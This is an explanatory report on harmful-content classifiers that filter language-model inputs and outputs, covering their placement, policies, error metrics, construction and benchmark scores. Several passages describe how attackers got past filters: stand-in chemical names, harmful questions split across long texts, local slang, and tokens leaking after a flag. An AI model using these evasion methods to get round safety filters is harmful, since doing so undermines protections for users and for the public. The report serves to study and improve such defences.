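# Harmful-content classifiers as input and output filters for language models: how accurate they are and what gets past them

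## What is a harmful-content filter, and where does it sit around a language model?

A harmful-content filter is software that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model and acts when the text looks harmful. It uses a classifier, which is a model that assigns a text a label or a score, in this case for how likely the text is to be harmful under a stated policy. A classifier becomes a filter when its output triggers an action, such as blocking a request or halting an answer. The language model that writes the answers is called the protected model.

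The companies that sell access to large models run these filters and also supply tools for developers to build their own. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of the controls that can operate while a model is in use, lists examples of both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on its own servers that can prevent a model from generating an answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers developers a free moderation service for text and images, and a toolkit for checking inputs and outputs against rules they write themselves.

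### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chat service which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. An input filter checks the question before the protected model answers. The filter's classifier scores the question, and the filter acts if the score is above a set threshold. This question should score low, so it goes through and the model writes an answer. An output filter then checks the answer, either when it is complete or while the model is still writing it, and text that passes reaches the user. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes this arrangement. A program called Guard sits between the user and the model, and every request and answer passes through it.

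What happens when a filter flags text depends on whether the text is a prompt or an answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters around the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. If the filter flags a prompt, the service returns an error instead of an answer. If it flags an answer, the service usually returns an empty one, with a code that gives the filter as the reason. But many chat services stream their answers, showing each piece as the model writes it, so users still receive any pieces sent before the flag. Microsoft's filter also fails open, which means that a request completes unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The developer's only sign of this is an error entry in the response.

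When an answer is streamed, the output filter has to judge unfinished text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output filter for Claude that scores, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. Generation stops once the score crosses a threshold. Harmful text can still get out if generation doesn't stop promptly. In their tests, one attack seemed to beat the system completely until the team found that a coding mistake was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

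Refusal is the bluntest response to a flag. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a softer one, in which another Claude model answers the flagged request. For some categories of request, the substitute is a less capable model. Developers have to switch this fallback on, and for some categories Anthropic recommends no substitute, so the refusal stands. After a fallback, later turns in the conversation generally go straight to the substitute for about an hour. PLLuM's Guard can try to repair a flagged answer by prompting the model for a revision, which it checks and then returns.

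A filter can also let the exchange run and log it for review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company sometimes runs a slower, more careful classifier in the background so that OpenAI can step in afterwards without making the user wait. OpenAI also pairs its automated systems with human reviewers.

### Filters and trained refusals

A refusal can come from the language model or from a filter outside it, and users often cannot tell which. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model's refusal is an answer it generates itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers receive a refusal by the model as standard text, while a refusal by the classifier arrives with a status code. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that "don't directly influence the model's behavior", and the model receives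 no feedback when a filter blocks its response.

Developers use both trained refusals and filters, partly because an attacker then has to defeat two systems with one prompt, and partly because a filter is easier to change. When a new kind of attack turns up, they can retrain the filter without altering the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues measured how much this helps on a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard so that its weaknesses can be measured and fixed. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training. Trained refusals reduced that to about 14%, adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and filtering both input and output reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low probably because testers had watered down their questions to get past the filters, so the drop from 16% to 14% is weak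 evidence of how well trained refusals work against a blunt request.

A larger automated test supports this. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the company's work, reports results for 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A 2024 Claude model blocked 14% of these prompts without filters and over 95% with filters. Anthropic built the filters and ran the test, and trained refusals have improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still puts classifiers around Astra.

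A second layer of defense helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. If each layer lets through one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But the second layer adds nothing against a disguise that works on both. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses, reports a prompt written with Singaporean acronyms and slang that got past both the model's trained refusals and OpenAI's moderation classifier. The local classifier caught it.

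### What each position misses

An input filter runs before the model answers, so it has to treat a worrying question as if it will get a worrying answer, even though a well-trained model often declines or replies safely. An output filter checks the answer itself. This matters because an answer can be polite and free of profanity and still contain detailed instructions for illicit activity, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) points out.

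*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference. The researchers, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, collected answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to 1,250 hand-written English prompts touching on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and tested Microsoft's own production filter in each position. "Usefulness" is the share of all prompts for which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer, and "harmful exposure" is the share for which the user sees a harmful one.

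| Placement of the filter | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Output only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Input and output | 45.84% | 0.96% |
| Output only, rewriting flagged answers | 95.04% | 2.40% |

Adding an input filter to the output filter blocked 18 more harmful answers and 498 more acceptable ones. The measure somewhat overstates the output filter's advantage, because it counts a refusal that engages with the question as a useful answer. The team deliberately loaded the prompt set with harmful material, so some of the acceptable answers that the input filter blocked were only well-written refusals. The setups ranked in the same order, with much smaller gaps, on a public set of 5,654 prompts to a chatbot, where usefulness was 92.55% with the output filter, 84.31% with the input filter and 83.20% with both. A developer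 worried about insults can reasonably use the output filter alone, while one worried about weapons may well accept the loss of useful answers and use both.

Output filters have drawbacks that are not in the table. They either delay the streamed text or retract text that the user has already read. If the model can use tools, for example to send an email or run a program, the action may be complete before the filter processes any output. Hu and colleagues note that such systems need checks on the input or on the action itself.

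An output filter that doesn't see the request may also misread the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got a model to use innocent stand-in names for sensitive chemicals. The answer looks harmless without the request that set up those names. Attackers could also get past input filters by scattering fragments of a harmful question through a long, innocuous text. The question often became recognisable only once the model began to piece it together. Anthropic's later systems therefore use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request.

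### Harmful under which policy?

A harmful-content classifier applies a written policy that defines what counts as harmful, so its "harmful" label means only "harmful under this policy." In Anthropic's example, the policy allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

Companies use different categories. Microsoft's main filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. It puts weapons under violence and harassment under hate. OpenAI's moderation service, as Saglam and Kalogerias describe it, scores 13 categories. It separates harassment from hate and has a category for illicit activity, which Microsoft's filter lacks. The classifiers on Anthropic's newest models have categories for cyberattacks, biological harm and other harms under its usage policy, plus two that are harder to call harm in the ordinary sense: help with building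 competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning.

Even a detailed policy leaves room for judgement. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* includes "promotion of harm at medium intensity" in its definition of medium severity, so the people who label the examples have to decide what counts as medium. What counts as harmful also depends on local context, which is why Singapore wrote its own policy. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier is trained on labelled examples and isn't given the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as text alongside the content, so a developer can change the policy by editing that text.

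Measured accuracy therefore depends on the policy as well as the classifier. Letting a particular insult through can be a miss under one policy and correct under another.

### Counting the errors

Given a policy that defines which requests are harmful, a few numbers describe how well a filter performs. In an invented example, a filter receives 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. A classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags every request that scores above a threshold. The table shows the results for the same classifier at three thresholds.

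| | How to compute it | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | count | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests let through | count | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | count | 9 | 45 | 180 |
| Harmless requests let through | count | 891 | 855 | 720 |
| Recall | harmful flagged ÷ all harmful | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Miss rate | harmful let through ÷ all harmful | 40% | 20% | 5% |
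| False positive rate | harmless flagged ÷ all harmless | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | harmful flagged ÷ all flagged | 87.0% | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 71.0% | 71.1% | 50.7% |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all requests | 6.9% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 125 requests, 80 of them harmful, so its precision is 64%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 15 more harmful requests but also blocks 135 more harmless ones. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. It would be lower at every one of these thresholds in live traffic, where far fewer than one request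 in ten is harmful.

Most papers on guard models (language models trained or prompted to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe) report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is useful for ranking classifiers but is a poor guide to what users will experience. The invented filter has nearly the same F1 at settings of 0.9 and 0.5, but the stricter setting, 0.5, misses half as many harmful requests and flags five times as many harmless ones.

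The flag rate is how often the filter flags an exchange. It is the only measure here that needs no labels, so it is the practical one for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, or one exchange in 2,000. A low flag rate means few interruptions, but a filter that misses nearly all harmful content would also have a low flag rate.

The threshold is partly a commercial setting. Microsoft blocks medium- and high-severity content by default, in both prompts and answers. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models let the developer pick a threshold for each category, and the default is off for Gemini 2.5 and later. OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores but doesn't disclose the thresholds it uses to flag content. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks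 within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on a collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations.

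## How is such a classifier built?

A filter compares a classifier's score with a threshold, and what the score measures varies between classifiers. In the oldest design covered here, it predicts how many readers would object to a comment. Later designs give each category of harm its own score, or base the score on how likely a language model is to output "unsafe" rather than "safe". All of them learn from examples labelled by people or other models, so they learn the labellers' mistakes as well as their judgements.

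### Toxicity scores from crowd ratings

Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 after research with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. In that research, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon looked for personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages (*Ex Machina*, 2016). Only about 1% of comments were attacks, so a random sample would have given a classifier few examples to learn from. They therefore added comments by users who had been blocked for personal attacks, and about 17% of these comments were attacks. At least ten crowd workers rated each of the 115,737 comments in the final set.

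The raters often disagreed. If seven out of ten called a comment an attack, the usual practice would be to label it an attack and ignore the other three. The team also tried keeping the split as a label of 0.7, and this produced better classifiers, even for predicting the majority's view. A score of 0.7 from such a classifier means that about 70% of raters would probably call the comment an attack. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

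The classifier was simple. It counted short runs of characters and fed the counts to a small neural network. This probably handles misspelt swear words better than counting whole words. The classifier's labels were about as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

Perspective applied this approach to toxicity, a broader concept. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Perspective also returns scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, among others. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the raters could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the published definition requires both.

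Jigsaw's later models were far larger. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe one that works on the raw bytes of a comment instead of a fixed vocabulary, so it can handle many languages, emojis and odd spellings. It first learned from web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, by filling in stretches of text that the researchers had removed. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity, as *A New Generation of Perspective API* reports. The model's last layer reduces a comment to a single number, z, and a function called the sigmoid turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

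score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

The score is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.88 when z is 2. More outputs of the same kind can provide scores for subtypes such as obscenity. The version that Jigsaw launched in December 2021, for ten new languages, had 268 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) and typically responded in about 200 milliseconds.

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using the early service for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It suggested using the service to help human moderators choose what to review. Researchers nevertheless used Perspective for more than comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

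Perspective was a poor fit for that work. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it ignores most of a long chatbot answer. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when another team rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Researchers who compared an old score with a new one could have mistaken this change for progress in the language models.

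Perspective is still running in October 2026, but it will stay active only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. It says demand for a standalone service of this kind has fallen.

### A separate score for each harm

OpenAI's moderation service scores each category of harm separately instead of giving a toxicity score, which is of little use against a polite request for help with a crime. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built an early version.

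One such classifier is a small GPT model, the kind of network that generates text, with its final layer replaced by eight small output networks. Five of these score sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three score severe forms of harm: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Each gives a separate score between 0 and 1, so the same text can score high for both hate and violence. The developers found less interference between categories with separate output networks than with one shared network.

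Finding examples was harder. In a random selection of the text passing through OpenAI's service, only 0.09% involved self-harm and 0.03% contained hateful threats. Paying people to label random samples would mostly buy labels for harmless text. The team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next:

1. Take a large random sample of real traffic and mask personal information.
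2. Score it with the current classifier.
3. Pick some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
4. Have people label these texts, add them to the training data and train the classifier again.

In a test of this method, each round scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected texts, about 22 times their share of a random selection. That is about 13 threats per round instead of fewer than one. The method mainly selects texts that the classifier scores as likely to be harmful or as borderline, so if a new kind of harm scores near zero, examples can enter the training data only through the random picks.

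OpenAI also used GPT-3, an earlier language model, to write examples of rare harms. Other artificial examples corrected a specific mistake. Early versions of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful, apparently because such words often appeared in hateful training texts. The team filled the same insulting sentence templates with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier had to learn from the combination of target and insult. These examples helped, but adding much more machine-written text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

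The team also checked the human labels for errors. It periodically split its training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used each classifier to score the other half. Staff rechecked a sample of the texts where the score contradicted the human label. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled every disputed text.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the current version, which dates from September 2024. The model also accepts images, but for only six of its 13 categories. It builds on GPT-4o, a much more capable model than the original. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 for violence are violent under OpenAI's definition.

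Developers can set their own thresholds for each category, but OpenAI warns that these may need adjusting when it upgrades the model. They get the scores for a streamed answer only after it finishes, so the service can't stop an answer halfway. They also can't add categories, so a bank that wants to block investment advice, for example, needs another classifier.

### Guard models and the probability of "unsafe"

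Guard models avoid fixed categories by including the policy in the input. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, pioneered this approach, according to *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026). Meta built it by further training a general language model on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers.

Llama Guard receives one block of text containing an instruction to check for unsafe content, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, and the conversation. The instruction specifies whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's answer. The model then writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the numbers of the categories that the text violates.

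A developer can use the word itself or calculate a score from it. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", the probability of an unsafe verdict is:

P(unsafe) = exp(u) ÷ (exp(u) + exp(s))

If u is 3 and s is 2, the formula gives 0.73. The model would most likely write "unsafe", but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would let the text through. Only the gap between the logits matters, because the formula is the same sigmoid that Perspective uses, with u − s in place of z. A language model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, but after this kind of training nearly all of it falls on the two verdict words, so the simpler formula gives almost the same result.

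Meta trained the model to judge text against the categories listed in its input, because a general model might ignore the list and apply a different standard of harm. In some training examples, the researchers deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A developer who removes a category from the input can then expect the model to stop flagging that kind of content, at least most of the time.

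Later guard models kept the basic method but changed the questions or the labels. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Identifying refusals helps developers measure how often a model refuses requests. WildGuard's training data also includes many jailbreak prompts, so that it learns to recognise disguised harmful requests.

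Google's ShieldGemma outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a text breaks a policy, and developers can calculate a score from the logits for those two words. IBM's Granite Guardian, which comes in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters, detects harmful content. In systems that look up documents before answering, it can also check whether the documents are relevant and whether they support the answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters.

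Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a middle label, "controversial", for text that is harmful under some policies and acceptable under others. A children's service can block this text and a service for adults can allow it, both without retraining the model. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages.

Qwen3Guard comes in two forms. One generates a verdict on a complete text, as Llama Guard does. The other uses a small classifier, attached to the model's final layer, to label each token of an answer as it arrives. This lets a filter stop a streamed answer partway through without reprocessing the text from the beginning each time a new piece appears.

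### Reasoning about a policy at run time

Llama Guard was trained on one set of categories, so a developer who writes very different ones can't count on the same accuracy. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to apply policies outside its training data. The company released it in October 2025 in two sizes, about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and trained both from its gpt-oss reasoning models. The developer's policy can include definitions, exceptions and examples. The model writes out how the policy applies to the text and then gives its verdict.

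For example, a user might ask a writing assistant for "a voicemail in which a kidnapper threatens to kill a man's son if he calls the police". The request could come from a novelist or from someone who plans to send the message. Two companies might screen it with the same classifier but different policies.

| | Crime-writing tool | Reading app for young children |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Flag threats against a real, identifiable person. Allow threats between characters in a story. | Flag any threat of death, and any request to write one, including in fiction. |
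| How it applies | The request names nobody real and describes the caller as a character would be described. | The request asks for a death threat. The policy makes no exception for stories. |
| Verdict | Allow | Flag |

If the user adds the full name and address of a neighbour, the crime-writing policy also leads to a flag.

OpenAI's moderation service would give the original request the same violence score in both products. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their categories count "I will kill you" as violence, even though it may be acceptable in fiction. The children's app could lower its threshold for violence, but it would then probably block some history lessons too. The crime-writing tool has a harder problem, because a threshold high enough to let through fictional threats may also let through real ones.

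This flexibility requires more time and computing power, because a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content to send to the reasoning model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model writes it, so the probability of the verdict word is likely to be close to 0 or 1, which leaves the developer little room to adjust a threshold.

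### The return of small encoders

Some developers have built much smaller models instead. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters and compare it with models of 7 to 27 billion. They argue that moderation is a classification problem and that generating a verdict word by word is a slow way to solve it.

Most guard models are decoders, which process text from left to right and write their output one token at a time. GLiGuard is an encoder. It processes the whole text at once, with every word able to influence the interpretation of every other, and produces scores without writing anything. Perspective's 2021 model also used an encoder for scoring, but GLiGuard takes the names of its labels as part of the input:

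1. The developer lists the tasks to run, such as judging safety or identifying the type of harm, with the possible labels for each. The text to check follows.
2. The encoder processes the list and the text together in one pass. This gives each label an internal representation that depends on the text.
3. A small network turns each representation into a logit.
4. Where only one label can apply, as with "safe" and "unsafe", the logits compete for a total probability of 1. Where several can apply, each gets its own sigmoid score, and the model assigns every label that reaches 0.5.

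A classifier can label text as safe or unsafe, detect refusals, and identify 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. A fixed rule then treats the text as unsafe if the classifier assigned any category of harm, even if it also labelled the text safe. This catches more harmful prompts but adds false alarms on borderline ones.

GLiGuard's training data came from WildGuard's public collection. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label unsafe examples with harm categories and jailbreak strategies, so GLiGuard's more detailed labels partly reproduce GPT-4.1's classifications.

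The gain in speed is large. The team measured the delay for texts of two lengths on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip:

| Model | Parameters | Delay for 64 tokens | Delay for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 ms | 486 ms |

These are the developers' own measurements. ShieldGemma is the largest model in the table but is still faster than Qwen3Guard, because it writes only "Yes" or "No" while Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict. Much of the delay therefore comes from the length of the output. A developer who needs only a score could save some time by stopping a guard model once it has written the verdict word.

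Processing 16 texts at a time, GLiGuard handled 253 per second and the larger Qwen3Guard handled 19, so a company would have to pay for about 13 chips running Qwen3Guard to match one running GLiGuard. On the team's tests, GLiGuard's average F1 was within two points of the best larger model for both prompts and answers.

GLiGuard is less flexible than its input format suggests. Developers can choose which of the supported tasks and labels to run, but a short label description has little room for a rule like the crime-writing tool's exception for fictional characters. Zaratiana and colleagues leave broader tests on other sets of categories to future work. They also want to make the model less sensitive to harmless words that sound dangerous and better at spotting harmful requests framed as role-play.

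Small encoders also take little compute to train. Bielik Guard, a Polish classifier with versions of about 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters, took about two hours to train on A100 hardware. More than 1,500 volunteers supplied over 60,000 ratings of the 6,885 texts in its dataset. Like the Wikipedia researchers a decade earlier, Wróbel and colleagues trained on the share of raters who chose each label, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful is treated differently from one that all of them called hateful.

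Its first release flagged too much text as crime-related. The developers fixed this by correcting a threshold and left the training unchanged. Adjusting a threshold changes how readily the classifier flags text as crime-related, but not what it counts as crime. For the smaller model, the false positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on a separate set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, also fell, from 70.2% to 55.7%.

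## How accurate are the classifiers on public tests?

Developers compare classifiers on public test sets of requests or answers, each labelled harmful or harmless. The best open guard models average an F1 of about 89% on requests and 84% on answers. But a guard model can come first on one test set and last on another, because the sets differ in their policies, their labellers and their share of harmful text.

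### What the test sets contain

Five public test sets are commonly used to measure how well classifiers detect harmful requests. The labels in OpenAI Moderation follow OpenAI's own policy. ToxicChat has 10,000 real user queries, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 sorts harm into 12 main categories and nine finer ones, according to *Opir* (2026). WildGuardTest, from the developers of WildGuard, contains everyday requests and jailbreak prompts, all labelled by people. HarmBench is a red-teaming set made up entirely of harmful requests.

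Some of these sets also include answers, and three others mainly test answers. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the size and make-up of the six sets they used to test their own guard model:

| Test set | Answers | Share harmful | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | Answers to requests for harmful behaviour |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | Question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels |
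| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | Question-and-answer pairs with human labels, covering 14 categories of harm |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | Answers labelled under Nvidia's categories |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | Answers to everyday and jailbreak prompts |
| XSTest | 446 | 17.5% | Answers to prompts that sound dangerous, many of them harmless |

### How the guard models score

Zaratiana and colleagues compare GLiGuard with six larger guards. Two of them, PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Nvidia's NemoGuard, have not yet been mentioned in this report. The comparison also uses SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of plainly harmful requests. The table shows F1 scores in percent, with the best in each row in bold.

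| | GLiGuard 0.3B | WildGuard 7B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | NemoGuard 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B | ShieldGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | | | | | | | |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.0 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 68.8 | **81.0** | 73.5 | 80.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 86.1 | **86.8** | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.7 | 99.5 | **100.0** | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 84.4 |
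| HarmBench | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | **100.0** | 75.2 | 97.2 | 57.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.5 | **88.9** | 88.1 | **88.9** | 81.6 | 73.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 87.7 | 88.0 | **89.4** | 88.7 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| **Answers** | | | | | | | |
| HarmBench | **91.0** | 86.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 62.9 |
| SafeRLHF | **84.5** | 64.2 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 84.4 | 79.5 | **86.6** | 78.5 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
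| XSTest | 74.3 | **94.7** | 63.4 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| Average | 82.7 | 82.4 | 69.3 | **84.1** | 75.9 | 70.8 | 66.5 |

Qwen3Guard has a perfect score on HarmBench's requests but the lowest score of the seven guards on OpenAI Moderation. A guard that flags readily does well on HarmBench because it has no harmless requests to flag by mistake. Such a guard probably does badly on OpenAI Moderation because OpenAI's policy allows some of the content the guard flags. PolyGuard has the best average on requests but the second-worst on answers, so a developer who chose an output filter by its request scores could end up with a weak one.

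Llama Guard 3's scores vary even more in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which compares five guards on ten public test sets. It ranked first on OpenAI Moderation, with 79.0%, and last on ToxicChat, with 29.9%. All five guards had difficulty with ToxicChat, where the best score was only 54.9%.

Careless testing doesn't explain these swings, because Oblakov and colleagues reran some of the tests and got almost the same results. WildGuard, for example, scored 84.1% on BeaverTails in their run and 84.4% in the table. Zaratiana and colleagues probably reused published figures for the other guards' scores on answers, since the numbers match those that Lenin and colleagues credit to Qwen3Guard's technical report.

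F1 can also be misleading when most of a test set is harmful. On SafeRLHF, a filter that flagged every answer would have 100% recall and 55.2% precision, which gives an F1 of 71.1%. Six of the seven guards in the table score lower, even though they are far more useful than a filter that blocks everything, because F1 doesn't count the harmless answers that a filter lets through.

### Safety-Flag: which errors does each model make?

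F1 doesn't show which kind of error a classifier mostly makes, so *Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, September 2026) measures misses and false positives separately. It takes about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, or about 1,400 in all. Roughly half are harmful, so a model can't do well by flagging everything.

Four of the sets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard's set and the first version of Aegis. The other three are less about chatbots. Ethics describes moral and immoral actions, and ToxiGen has statements about groups of people, many of them hostile without using a slur. ToxiChat, which is a different set from ToxicChat, contains offensive dialogue based on Reddit posts.

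Hu tested six general-purpose open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four guard models and three reference models, two of them from OpenAI. Hu used the same instruction to ask each general-purpose model whether to flag an item and how confident it was. The guards used their own formats. Hu left Ethics out of the guard comparison because these guards detect unsafe content rather than make general moral judgements.

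| Classifier | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards flagged harmless text less often than the average general-purpose model did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Hu attributes some of these misses to the guards' policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which covers 14 types. A developer who needs only ShieldGemma's four types may find that it misses a much smaller share.

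WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance of errors, but their training data overlaps with the test sets of the same name. All four guards date from 2024, and Hu didn't include Qwen3Guard or other newer models. Although the miss rates are good evidence about these four guards, they are therefore weak evidence about the newer ones a developer could install today.

The general-purpose models varied even more. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, flagging 9.7% of harmless items and missing 19.4% of harmful ones.

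Llama's result depends partly on how the researcher asks the question. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked the same model to classify requests from five test sets, and it averaged an F1 of 82.9%. Their test items were different, but the wording of the instruction probably affected the result too. In Hu's test, the model chose "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it through. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. For OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 2, the swap sometimes turned a model that mostly missed harm into one that mostly flagged harmless text, or the reverse.

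### What a confidence score is worth

A well-calibrated classifier that is 90% confident should be right nine times out of ten. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. The researcher sorts its decisions into groups by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

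Suppose a classifier makes 100 decisions. In 60 of them, its confidence averages 0.95 but only 48 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. In the other 40, its confidence averages 0.70 and 26 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which means the classifier's confidence is on average 11 percentage points too high.

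All six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag were overconfident, with calibration errors ranging from about 0.13 for OLMo 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3.1. The guards were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.13 on the sets that didn't overlap with their training data. A model can have a low calibration error and still be a poor filter. OLMo 2 had one of the lowest errors of the six but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its error was 0.063 on harmless items but 0.310 on harmful ones, where it was far more confident than its accuracy justified.

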